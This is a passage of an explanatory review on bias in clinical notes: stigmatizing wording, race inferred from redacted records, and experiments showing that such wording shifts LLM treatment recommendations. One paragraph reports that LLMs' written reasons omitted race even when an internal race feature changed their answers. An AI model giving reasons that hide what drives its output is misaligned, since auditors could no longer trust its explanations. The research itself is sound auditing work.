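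The researchers suggest that clinicians may be overcorrecting for their own bias, though they know of no direct evidence for this in health care. A simpler possibility is that Black patients' files contained more text, which would raise the chance of finding at least one sentence of each kind. The researchers compared short and long hospital stays separately and found the gap in stigmatizing language in both, but their main models do not include the number of sentences. Race was also uncertain because it was missing for 45% of patients, and the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

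Some of the credibility results also differ from the usual pattern. Beach and colleagues found that terms for drug-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients than in other patients' notes, unlike every other term they tested. They suspect that clinicians know the stereotype and avoid the words. Clinicians also described Asian patients more favourably than White patients, with 15% lower odds of an undermining phrase and 30% higher odds of a supporting one. For Hispanic patients, the overall odds of an undermining phrase were about the same as for White patients, but clinicians cast doubt on their sincerity less often and on their ability to give a clear history more often.

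In emergency psychiatry, which groups seem to be described most negatively depends on whether one counts negative sentences or calculates their share of the note. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to label every sentence in the first emergency psychiatric note of 29,005 patients. The model was instructed to imagine being the patient and say how each sentence felt. Black patients' notes had fewer negative sentences than most other groups' notes, averaging 6.6, compared with 7.1 for Asian patients. But their notes were the shortest, at 27.1 sentences, so the negative share was among the highest, at 24%.

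The differences are small, and race accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in the share of negative sentences. Diagnosis could explain much of the racial difference. Negative sentences made up 28% of the notes about patients with schizophrenia and related disorders and 22% of the other notes. About 36% of the Black patients had such a diagnosis, compared with 21% of the White patients. If race made no difference within each diagnosis, the expected share would be 24% for Black patients, which is what the researchers found, and 23% for White patients.

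Valentine and colleagues interpret the negative share as a measure of patients' exposure to clinician bias. In their model, Black patients had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, but the difference was no longer significant once the model included the negative share. This would fit the idea that bias leads to both harsh notes and harsh diagnoses, but it would also fit a group of patients with more severe symptoms, because an accurate description of a psychotic episode is unpleasant to read. The researchers did not measure symptom severity, but they argue that it is an unlikely explanation because the LLM often refused to label the most disturbing sentences. Less extreme descriptions of symptoms could still have counted as negative.

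The largest difference concerns gender-expansive patients, people whose identity falls outside or extends beyond the usual categories of male and female, including transgender people. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) had people read 754 notes from a Boston hospital and found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of comparison notes. Much of this was misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he". Without misgendering, the rate for gender-expansive patients was still 41.8%, and the adjusted odds ratio fell from 4.87 to 2.12.

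The researchers found gender-expansive patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the sample leaves out people whose gender identity was never recorded in their notes. They adjusted for race, age and language but not for diagnosis. Their examples of stigmatizing language include "Pt agitated" and a note that a patient left against medical advice, both of which may accurately record events. If gender-expansive patients were more likely to come to hospital in a mental health crisis, part of the difference that remained after adjustment would reflect the reason for the visit.

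### Class and family type

These studies provide much less evidence about class than about race. Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income or education. Valentine and colleagues had the median household income of each patient's postcode area, but used it to predict diagnoses, not to compare the wording of notes.

In a Chicago study, Sun and colleagues found that notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, had 2.66 times the odds of containing a negative descriptor compared with notes about privately insured patients, after adjusting for race and other illnesses. This is slightly more than the ratio for race. Notes about patients on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, had 2.08 times the odds. Insurance is an imprecise measure of class because some people qualify for either programme through disability, and the simple illness score used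 in the adjustment may not capture how difficult their care is.

In the same study, unmarried patients had 2.12 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with married patients. "Unmarried" covers widows, students and couples who live together as well as lone parents, so the figure cannot show how staff write about lone mothers.

The birth notes contain more about family life because staff often mention the baby's father. Hulchafo and colleagues included a category of positive language for signs of power or privilege, such as a father who works for a prominent company or a patient who describes a strong marriage. This language appeared in the notes of about 13% of both Black and White patients but only 7% of Hispanic patients. The adjusted odds of it appearing were 38% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. The researchers noticed that staff recorded a partner's job for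 some patients and not for others, even though it had little to do with their care. A classifier could learn to treat such remarks as a sign of low risk, and it would then not lower its risk estimate for a family whose nurse never asked about the partner's job.

None of these hospital studies compares lone mothers with couples, measures how often notes omit the father, or counts remarks that blame a mother for her partner's violence. One of the birth notes may contain such a remark. Its writer describes a patient as "still married to her husband" and adds that he was reportedly abusive. "Still" can imply that she should have left. The researchers kept remarks about partners in their analysis because these remarks may reflect bias, but did not report them separately.

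### How the counts go wrong

The simplest way to count stigmatizing language is with a word list. A list ignores context, so it can flag ordinary medical phrases as stigmatizing. "Control" is on some lists because "poorly controlled diabetes" can seem to blame the patient, but a search for the word will also find "pain control" and "birth control". "Failure" can refer to a patient's failure to attend an appointment or to heart failure.

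Words such as "control" and "failure" can dominate a word count. Himmelstein and colleagues include both in their list, and report that "control" appeared 14,634 times in their notes and "failure" 25,899 times. Yet they counted only 1,197 notes (2.5%) as containing any listed word. The count for "failure" and the count of notes could both be right only if those notes used "failure" more than 20 times each on average. The article does not explain this, so it is unclear which words produced the 2.5%.

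Researchers also disagree about which terms belong on a list of stigmatizing language. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares four published lists that together contain 321 terms. Only 45 terms appear on two or more lists, and only three ("unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent") appear on all four. A recent study of AI-drafted notes lists "declines" as stigmatizing, while the birth study gives a patient who "declines epidural" as an example of positive language.

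A detector trained on hand-labelled sentences can take context into account. The Chicago classifier learned to ignore the phrase "non-compliant balloon", which refers to a medical device. The credibility detector learned that "he insists he has stopped drinking" expresses doubt, but that saying a patient insists on seeing a cardiologist only describes a demand.

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a detector with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

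F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The Chicago classifier scored 0.935, where a perfect detector would score 1. Such checks used to be rare. In *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine studies published up to April 2022, and only the Chicago study had measured its detector's accuracy.

A classifier that performs well on one hospital's records may perform worse on another's. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on obstetric notes from New York. Its F1 score was 0.96 on other notes from the same source but below 0.70 on notes from a Boston hospital. This is partly because a word can be a neutral clinical term in one specialty and a judgement in another.

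Accuracy can also vary between categories. In the birth study, the detector scored 0.9 for language about marginalized identities but only 0.6 for language that questions a patient's credibility. It found credibility-questioning language for only 16 of the 18,646 patients, while Lee and colleagues found doubt in 71% of admission notes, so studies of seemingly the same thing can report very different rates. In emergency psychiatry, the LLM's negative labels had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.70, but these figures come from a check of only 30 sentences per label type.

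A detector that makes the same errors for every group will usually make a real difference look smaller. Beach and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their detector's mistakes would make them understate the racial gap. But errors may differ between groups. When Xue and colleagues tested a detector on their own notes, its false positive rate differed by almost 16 percentage points between gender-expansive patients and the comparison group.

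An error of that size could create an apparent difference between groups where none exists. Suppose 10% of notes in each of two groups contain stigmatizing language, and a detector catches 80% of them in both groups but wrongly flags 5% of the remaining notes in the first group and 20% in the second. It would flag 12.5% of all notes in the first group and 26% in the second, and a researcher would conclude that staff stigmatize the second group about twice as often. Using a different threshold for each group reduced the gap in Xue and colleagues' detector to less than 7 points, and to about 3 points when they excluded misgendering.

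Hospitals could use the same detectors to warn clinicians as they write. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* points out that clinicians who feel watched may leave out relevant details to avoid a warning. Such omissions would be worse than loaded words for any classifier that later needs those details from the notes.

### Notes drafted by AI

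AI note-taking tools could in principle make wording more uniform. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared drafts by two commercial tools with the versions clinicians signed at outpatient clinics in Irvine, California. They searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 listed terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the signed sections. Editing added listed terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every listed term from 2,371 others.

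The individual words make it much less certain that this result shows clinicians stigmatizing patients more than the software does. "Control" and "believes" account for 52% of matches in the drafts, and even "non-alcoholic" is among the 30 most frequent terms. The two words clinicians added most often were "states" and "apparently", which together make up more than a quarter of the additions. Some of these may express doubt, but "patient states" is also a standard way to record what someone said. Plainly negative terms were much rarer. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times, "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times.

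The researchers did not break the results down by race, insurance or any other patient characteristic, so it is unclear from their figures whether AI drafts reduce differences between groups or whether editing brings them back. If clinicians add "apparently" equally often for everyone, the extra doubt may be unpleasant for patients but would not make a classifier's errors uneven across groups.

### From a difference to a bias

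A doctor who writes that a Black patient "refused" a blood test may have chosen a harsher word than she would have used for a White patient who did the same thing, which would be differential documentation. Or the note may be accurate, because the patient refused a test that most others agreed to. Sun and colleagues add that a refusal can have causes outside the patient's control, such as cost or a well-founded distrust of hospitals. In that case the unfairness arose before the note was written, and rewording the note would not remove it.

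Intensive care notes from a Boston hospital, available to researchers in a public database, contain several misleading differences in how groups are described. Among men with septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection, the word "rude" appears 36 times in notes from 81 admissions of Black patients and once in notes from 712 admissions of White patients. All 36 uses come from a single sentence that staff copied from one note to the next, so the difference is not strong evidence of bias.

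The Boston notes also show how a standard word list can mislead. A widely used program that sorts words into psychological categories detects more negative emotional language in notes about Black patients with septicaemia. The words it most often counts as negative in the notes about men include "pain", "failure", "low" and "shock", which in intensive care are mostly symptoms and diagnoses. "Renal" and "diabetes" are also more common in the Black patients' notes, reflecting higher rates of kidney disease and diabetes. Illness therefore probably explains part of the apparent difference in tone. Words for anger and anxiety, which should better indicate a writer's attitude, are if anything more common in notes about White patients.

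Statistical adjustment can account for some of these explanations. In the credibility study, the odds ratio between Black and White patients was 1.55 before adjustment. It fell to 1.46 after adjustment for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 after further adjustment for mental illness, substance use, hospital department and type of clinician. Nearly half of the original excess was therefore associated with differences in who the patients were, what illnesses they had and where they received care. The rest could reflect bias or unmeasured factors.

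Adjustment can also remove some of the bias that a study is meant to find. The researchers know about substance use only from diagnoses in the record. If clinicians diagnose it more readily in Black patients, adjusting for the diagnosis hides part of that bias. The problem is even clearer in the birth notes, where Hispanic patients had 2.17 times the odds of language about marginalized identities compared with White patients before adjustment, but 0.90 times the odds after adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language. The category includes remarks that a patient is unmarried or unemployed, so adjusting for marital status partly removes what the detector was designed to detect.

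The right adjustments depend on the question. A researcher studying whether doctors are prejudiced against Black patients has reason to compare patients with the same insurance, but an auditor of a classifier should compare people with the same true condition, whatever their insurance. If the classifier makes more errors about Black patients because more of them are on Medicaid and staff write differently about Medicaid patients, those errors still affect Black patients.

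None of these studies can adjust for the patients' true condition, because their only data on the patients come from the records. Outside evidence could help, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues propose following a consultation from the audio recording through the transcript and draft to the signed note. A researcher could then hear whether a patient refused a test and see who introduced the word "refused".

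The structured part of the record may be enough to identify omissions in the notes. In the Boston database, the odds that an admission's notes mention an opioid painkiller are about 31% lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same diagnosis. Doctors may have given Black patients fewer painkillers, or given the same drugs and not mentioned them. White patients may also have had more past opioid misuse for doctors to record. The hospital logged each dose separately from the notes, so comparing the two would show which drugs patients received and which of those drugs the notes left out.

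## Tests of whether redacted notes still reveal race

A hospital that wants a classifier to treat patients alike might delete every mention of race from the notes before training it. Researchers can check how well this works by training a second model to predict each patient's race from the redacted notes. If the second model does better than chance, the notes still reveal race. This is called group leakage, and it is one of the five mechanisms by which differences in how groups are described can lead to more errors for some groups than others.

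### Nursing notes from Boston and New York

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues ran this test on nurses' notes from two hospitals. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supplied 668,768 notes about 28,032 patients, and Columbia University Medical Center in New York supplied about 3.6 million notes about 29,807 patients. The researchers included only patients whose self-reported race was White or Black. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black. Most patients were adults, but some were newborns in intensive care.

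The researchers chose which words to delete by training a logistic regression to predict race and checking its most heavily weighted words for explicit references to race. They removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White", in upper or lower case. They also removed area codes, hospital names and places such as Harlem and Brooklyn from the New York notes. They kept some nearly explicit references to patients' ethnicity, including "Russian" and "Hebrew".

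They then trained four models on the redacted notes. Two, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones), used word counts from all of a patient's notes. The third combined these two. The fourth was SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific abstracts. SciBERT can process only a short passage at a time, so it classified each note separately, and the researchers counted a patient as Black if it predicted this from any note. They ran it only on the Boston data, because the New York notes had to stay on a server without a suitable processor.

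The combined model did best, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York (guessing would give 0.5). The AUC was above 0.7 in every subgroup tested, including newborns and patients with diabetes.

An AUC of 0.83 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one patient. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that caught 75% of Black patients would also label 25% of White patients as Black. Boston had about nine White patients for every Black patient, so three quarters of the patients labelled Black would be White.

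### The words that reveal race

Many of the most predictive words fall into four types.

| Type of word | Predicts a Black patient | Predicts a White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), pale, rash |
| Religion, origin and family | Baptist, Bible, (family) members | kosher, Hebrew, Russian, husband |
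| Judgement | difficult, demanding | loving and caring |

Some of the differences in illness are real. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common among Black patients, so even accurate notes would reveal something about race. It is less clear whether the difference in anxiety is real. Adam and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors underdiagnose anxiety in Black patients.

The skin words are more worrying. "Mongolian" probably refers to Mongolian spots, a harmless birthmark that is common in babies with darker skin. But there is no clinical reason for Black patients to have fewer bruises or rashes. Nurses may be failing to notice them on dark skin, which the researchers point out is rarely pictured in dermatology textbooks. If nurses are missing them, a classifier that searches notes for early signs of pressure sores would miss more of them in Black patients.

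Among married women in Boston, nurses mentioned a husband in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. They mentioned "family members" in the notes of 14% and 22%, respectively. This is better evidence of differential documentation than most comparisons of wording, because hospital records listed all of these women as married. However, husbands who visit more often probably appear in the notes more often.

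The evidence on judgemental words is mixed. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In Boston, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. But of the "difficult" phrases that the researchers list, "difficult stick" has the largest gap (2.4% and 1.1%), and it means that the patient's veins are hard to get a needle into. "Very difficult" also has a gap of about one percentage point, but "very difficult to" has almost the same gap and may describe a task instead of a person.

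The evidence on "loving and caring" comes from SciBERT. The researchers added a remark by a White patient's nurse, which began "Loving and caring", to an excerpt from a Black patient's note that mentioned a visit by the patient's mother. The model's prediction changed from Black to White.

A Brazilian study gives a clearer example of a judgement that depends on race. In *Analysis of Case Notes to Provide Insights into Racial Inequality*, Ammari, Senteio and Ferreira (2025) trained a language model on 2,467 nursing notes about 459 patients. They found that the term "non-compliance" helped predict that a patient was Black. When patients of other races did not follow advice on salt or sugar, nurses tended to explain the circumstances instead. The model identified race with 86% accuracy, but the abstract does not mention redaction, so some notes may have stated the patient's race.

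Deleting the most revealing words only partly hides race. When Adam and colleagues removed common skin words from the Boston notes, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 0.73. Much of the remaining signal must come from many words, each only weakly related to race.

### Can physicians tell?

Adam and colleagues also showed ten redacted Boston notes, half of them about Black patients, to 42 physicians, who guessed each patient's race and rated their confidence. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. They identified 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black patients, because they answered "White" about two thirds of the time. When physicians said they had "some idea", they were right 40% of the time, although this figure comes from only 43 answers.

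The physicians' 54% and the AUC of 0.83 don't show that models are much better than physicians at inferring race from redacted notes. The researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four it had got wrong and two it was unsure about, so the model would also have scored about 50% on them. The physicians also saw one note per patient, whereas the best model used all of a patient's notes, an average of 24 in Boston. The survey does suggest that reading individual notes is a poor way to check whether redaction has worked.

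### A simulated treatment gap

A model that can infer race does not necessarily cause harm. To show how harm could arise, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and gave a random half of them an imaginary condition, such as acute pain, that called for treatment. They then assigned the treatment unfairly. For a gap of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it.

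Next, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients to predict who had been treated. The inputs were the words in the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition, but not race. They used the model to recommend treatment for the remaining patients and compared its recommendations for the two groups. They tried gaps from 10 to 50 points and averaged the results over 100 simulations.

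A 10-point gap in the training data led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. Both groups needed the treatment equally often, so the model would overlook more of the Black patients who needed it.

The gap shrinks because the notes reveal race imperfectly. Suppose doctors treat 80% of eligible White patients and 50% of eligible Black patients, and let q be the probability, given the notes, that a patient is Black. The best estimate of an eligible patient's chance of being treated is

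0.8 − 0.3q,

and the gap between the two groups' average estimates is

0.3 × (average q among Black patients − average q among White patients).

If the notes revealed race perfectly, q would be 1 for every Black patient and 0 for every White patient, and the model would reproduce the full 30-point gap. If they revealed nothing, q would be 0.5 for everyone and the gap would disappear. A 10-point gap corresponds to an average q of about 67% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, roughly what an AUC of 0.83 would produce if the scores followed bell curves. Part of the shrinkage could also come from measuring the two gaps on different groups of patients. The researchers define the training gap among eligible patients but do not say whether the gap in recommendations includes everyone.

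Redaction helped in this simulation, since a model with race as an input could have reproduced the whole gap. However, the researchers chose the size of the bias, so we cannot infer from it how large such gaps are in real hospitals.

### Penalising unequal error

Abulibdeh, Lin and colleagues at North York General Hospital and University Health Network (UHN), a hospital group in Toronto, had a different reason for predicting race from notes. Auditors need to know patients' race, but health records often lack it. *Integration of fairness-awareness into clinical language processing models* (2026) therefore tested whether models could recover race from the notes.

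An error in this study means assigning a patient to the wrong racial group. The researchers tried to make these errors more even by changing what the models minimise during training. In simplified form, the new quantity is

prediction error + λ × difference in error rates between racial groups,

where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. They based the penalty on equalised odds, a fairness criterion that requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

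The penalty substantially narrowed the gaps for some transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, particularly where the gaps had been severe. In other models it lowered overall accuracy or made the results unstable, according to *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post by one of the researchers. Disparities also remained between groups defined by race, sex and age together. UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care* reports that a network designed to follow the layered structure of the record was more accurate and fairer than the models that treat the record as one continuous text. Neither account gives figures for the size of these improvements.

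These results don't show whether redacted notes still reveal race. Neither account mentions removing race terms, and the post links the remaining disparities partly to how explicitly clinicians record information, which suggests that some notes stated race outright. The penalty also cannot restore facts that clinicians never wrote down, as with the 60 missed families in the earlier example.

### Removing more than race terms

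A California law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a version of the police report without names, race or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested this rule and the broader redaction done by their own software, which also removes locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour.

The researchers used 1,445 reports from 36 states. An LLM scored each report for many kinds of racial clue, from names to clothing and vehicles, and a logistic regression used the scores to predict whether the arrested person was White. To simulate redaction, they left out the scores for clues that redaction would remove. They calculated the AUC within each county because a prosecutor already knows where a case comes from.

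| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.82 |
| What remains after the required redaction | 0.70 |
| What remains after the wider redaction | 0.63 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.53 |

The required redaction removes about 40% of the signal above the basic facts, and the wider version removes about two thirds. These figures hold only if the software finds everything it should. In a separate check, it missed at least one name, race term or physical description in 3.3% of reports.

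Walia and colleagues would keep some clues to race. For example, they would keep a victim's quoted words in African American English because prosecutors need an accurate account of what the victim said. Clinical notes involve a similar trade-off, since the word "sickle" is a clue to race but also refers to a disease that affects treatment.

Clinical vocabulary alone can reveal race. Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024), in *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, searched primary care notes about 44,244 children and teenagers for 178 terms related to sleep. A model that used only the presence or absence of these terms predicted race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72. Notes about White children tended to name specific sleep problems, while notes about other children more often used broad descriptions or mentioned daytime effects such as napping and inattentiveness.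 A classifier that relied on the specific terms could therefore miss more sleep problems in children who aren't White.

The researchers argue that ideally these terms would not predict race at all. That standard would be fair only if sleep problems were the same in every group, which the notes cannot establish. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from patients' vital signs alone.

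Developers can also try to remove race from a model's internal data instead of from the notes. An LLM represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained an LLM to summarise hospital stays and then tried to predict race from its vectors. They used five racial categories with equal numbers of patients, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

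The researchers could predict race with about 23% accuracy from a single vector at the end of the input. They then trained the LLM to make race unpredictable from that vector, which lowered the accuracy to 20%. But when they averaged the vectors for the whole input, they could still predict race with up to 32% accuracy. Accuracy was about 30% for both the finished summaries and summaries written by clinicians. A summarising tool can therefore pass on some of the information about race in the original notes, even if one of its internal vectors reveals almost none.

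### What a prediction of race proves

A model's ability to predict race from redacted notes shows that the notes differ between groups. The difference may come from how staff write, but also from illness, family circumstances or care. A classifier trained for another purpose may not use the racial information in the notes.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) use chest X-rays to explain why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. Earlier researchers had taken a network trained to detect disease and replaced only its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. This worked, so they concluded that such networks were likely to use race when detecting disease.

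Glocker and colleagues object that the new layer can weight the same features differently from the old one. Suppose a network calculates two numbers, a and b, for each patient, where a + b indicates disease and a − b indicates race. Anyone with both numbers can work out the patient's race, but if the sum and the difference are unrelated, a disease score based on a + b does not depend on race. The researchers compare the earlier test to a diagnostic test that catches every real case but has an unknown false alarm rate.

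A failure to predict race is also hard to interpret, because the model may be too weak. When Walia and colleagues tried a different method on the unredacted police reports, it reached an AUC of only 0.67, compared with 0.82 for their main method. They think 1,445 reports were too few for it to learn from.

Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, looked for signs that a classifier depended on racial information. They represented each of 3.5 million pathology reports with 400 features, then trained one model to predict where the cancer began and another to predict race. Twelve features were among the 50 most important for both models. Removing them and retraining the cancer model lowered its accuracy by 0.07%, so the model probably did not depend much on any racial information in those features.

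Even so, recall differed between racial groups by 0.52 on average, and removing the features barely changed this. Some groups were small, with as few as 1,100 reports spread over 70 types of cancer, so a few errors could produce large gaps. The low overlap is still not evidence that the classifier errs equally across groups, although the researchers conclude that it has no significant demographic bias.

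In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break down an LLM's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In each of two small LLMs, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black identity. That feature alone predicted whether a discharge summary was about a Black patient with an AUC of 0.63 in one model and 0.72 in the other, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

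The researchers then artificially increased this feature while asking each LLM whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Increasing a corresponding feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the first model and raised it by 9 in the second. This shows that a model's internal representation of race can affect its output. But the feature also responds to drugs and violence, so increasing it may have introduced those ideas along with race. The effect may also be much smaller with ordinary notes.

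The LLMs also gave written reasons for their answers. None of these reasons mentioned race, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed its influence.

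## Experiments that change only the wording or the group

Comparisons of real notes cannot fully separate the wording from the patient's true condition, but an experiment can. The researcher prepares two versions of one note, keeps the facts the same, changes only the wording or the patient's stated group, and compares the decisions that follow. If f(x) is the decision based on note x, and x′ is the changed version, the effect of the change on that case is

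f(x′) − f(x).

The patient's illness, hospital and insurance are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference in the model's output. Researchers also need no reference standard, because they compare the two outputs with each other. An LLM can give different answers to the same text, so researchers either run each version several times or set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

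A rewording test changes how the note describes the patient, for example from "reports" to "claims". A swap test changes only the stated group, for example from "Mrs" to "Mr". Most early experiments on clinical LLMs were swap tests. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), for instance, compared eight models on standardised patient descriptions to see how attributes such as race affected their answers.

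### Doctors in training

Someone who has read one version of a note cannot judge the other afresh, so experiments with people randomly assign each reader one version. In 2018, researchers at a large US academic medical centre published such an experiment with 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). The note described a fictional man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. In the neutral version he "still has 10/10 pain", while in the stigmatizing version he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

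Readers of the stigmatizing version had worse attitudes towards the man, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for the neutral version. The residents also chose weaker pain treatment, averaging 4.7 instead of 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. The two notes differed in about 20 places, so the experiment cannot show which phrases mattered.

In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 366 medical students in the Chicago area. Students who read a stigmatizing description of a patient in opioid withdrawal chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices, which corresponds to a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The amount of teaching the students had received about addiction explained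 3.3%.

### Nine models and four patients

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. Clinical experts wrote four neutral notes, each about an invented patient with a different condition: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but does not show up on standard tests. The sickle cell note closely follows the one the doctors in training read.

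The researchers then prepared 21 stigmatizing changes for each note, seven of each type.

| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | range of motion testing is limited by discomfort | poor effort with range of motion testing |
| Blame | has not started the aquatic therapy | failed to start the aquatic therapy |
| Maligning | based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia | based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia |

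For each type, they made versions with 1, 4 and 7 changes. They also mixed the types in versions with 1, 4, 7, 14 and 21 changes. Including the neutral note, each condition had 15 versions. They produced each version for 128 patients who differed in name, age, gender and race. For sickle cell disease, every patient was Black, and sexual orientation varied instead of race. Each model therefore answered 1,920 queries per condition, or about 69,000 for the whole experiment.

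In each query, the model had to choose one of four treatment options. For the man with knee pain, the options were to continue the current plan (0 points), order an MRI scan (50), refer him to a surgeon (50), or do both (100). The researchers set the temperature to zero and turned off the models' reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not turn it off.

All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the note contained stigmatizing language. Changing a single sentence shifted the recommendations by a statistically significant amount, and more changes produced a larger shift. Language expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that a fibromyalgia note gives a model few objective findings to rely on once the writer has questioned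 the patient's account. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted most and GLM least, and some models' decisions stayed fairly stable in some conditions.

The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire on clinicians' attitudes, which asks how much the reader likes and respects the patient. Scores fell for every model in every condition, and blaming language lowered them most. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatizing language damages a model's representation of the patient even when its treatment decision stays the same. The questionnaire is weak evidence for that. One item asks how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and if the note calls a man "noncompliant", a model could answer "likely" just because the note contains that information.

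Wording affected both outcomes much more than the patient's stated name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a stigmatizing note could contain up to 21 changes, whereas changing a patient's race altered only a few words. The result still matters for auditors because staff use doubting or blaming words more often in notes about Black patients, so a model could pass a swap test and still treat Black and White patients differently in practice.

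### Less care or worse care

The treatment score is highest for the most comprehensive care, so a lower score shows that the decision changed, but not that it became wrong. Suppose a model recommends both the scan and the surgeon for 60 of 100 patients and only one of them for the other 40, for an average score of 80. With stigmatizing notes, it recommends both for 40 patients and only one for 60, and the average falls to 70. If all the patients need both, the model's errors have risen from 40 to 60. If they each need only one, and the model chose the right one whenever it recommended just one, its errors have fallen from 60 to 40. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because the researchers did not define a correct answer.

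The neutral and stigmatizing notes give identical vital signs and laboratory results, but some of the rewordings change other facts. The patient in the neutral sickle cell note "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the stigmatizing note he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". The stigmatizing version describes a more serious problem, and a careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading it. Likewise, a man in "obvious distress" becomes one who "appears to be in distress", and a patient who had no time for an exercise class becomes one who "no-showed".

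A word that expresses doubt can carry information. The neutral cirrhosis note records that the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while the stigmatizing note records that he "claims" this. Abstinence can matter when doctors consider a liver transplant. A reader may infer that the writer had a reason for doubt, such as a smell of alcohol or an earlier false statement. Relying on the word would make decisions more accurate if clinicians doubted patients only for good reasons. But if they doubt Black patients more readily without good reason, a model that relies on the word repeats their error. The paired notes show that the word has an effect, but whether that effect is a mistake depends on why clinicians use the word.

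The evidence is also narrower than the 128 patients per condition suggest, because they all share one underlying note. The ranking of the four conditions could reflect the particular notes the experts wrote. With ten notes about fibromyalgia, the researchers could have estimated how much the effect varies between notes.

Other experiments suggest that models do not respond to every change of tone. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional framing affects institutional decisions that follow fixed rules. Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions, was almost zero for LLMs (0.003), compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for people. If half of all applications succeed without the framing, an h of 0.003 would change that share by about 0.15 percentage points, while an h of 0.3 to 0.8 would change it by about 15 to 36 points.

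The two results are compatible. An emotional story may be irrelevant under a written rule, but Huang and colleagues gave the models no rule for choosing between treatments, and their wording was relevant to whether the patient was telling the truth. Stating criteria for each treatment might therefore reduce the effect of wording, though neither experiment tested this.

### Summaries of care records

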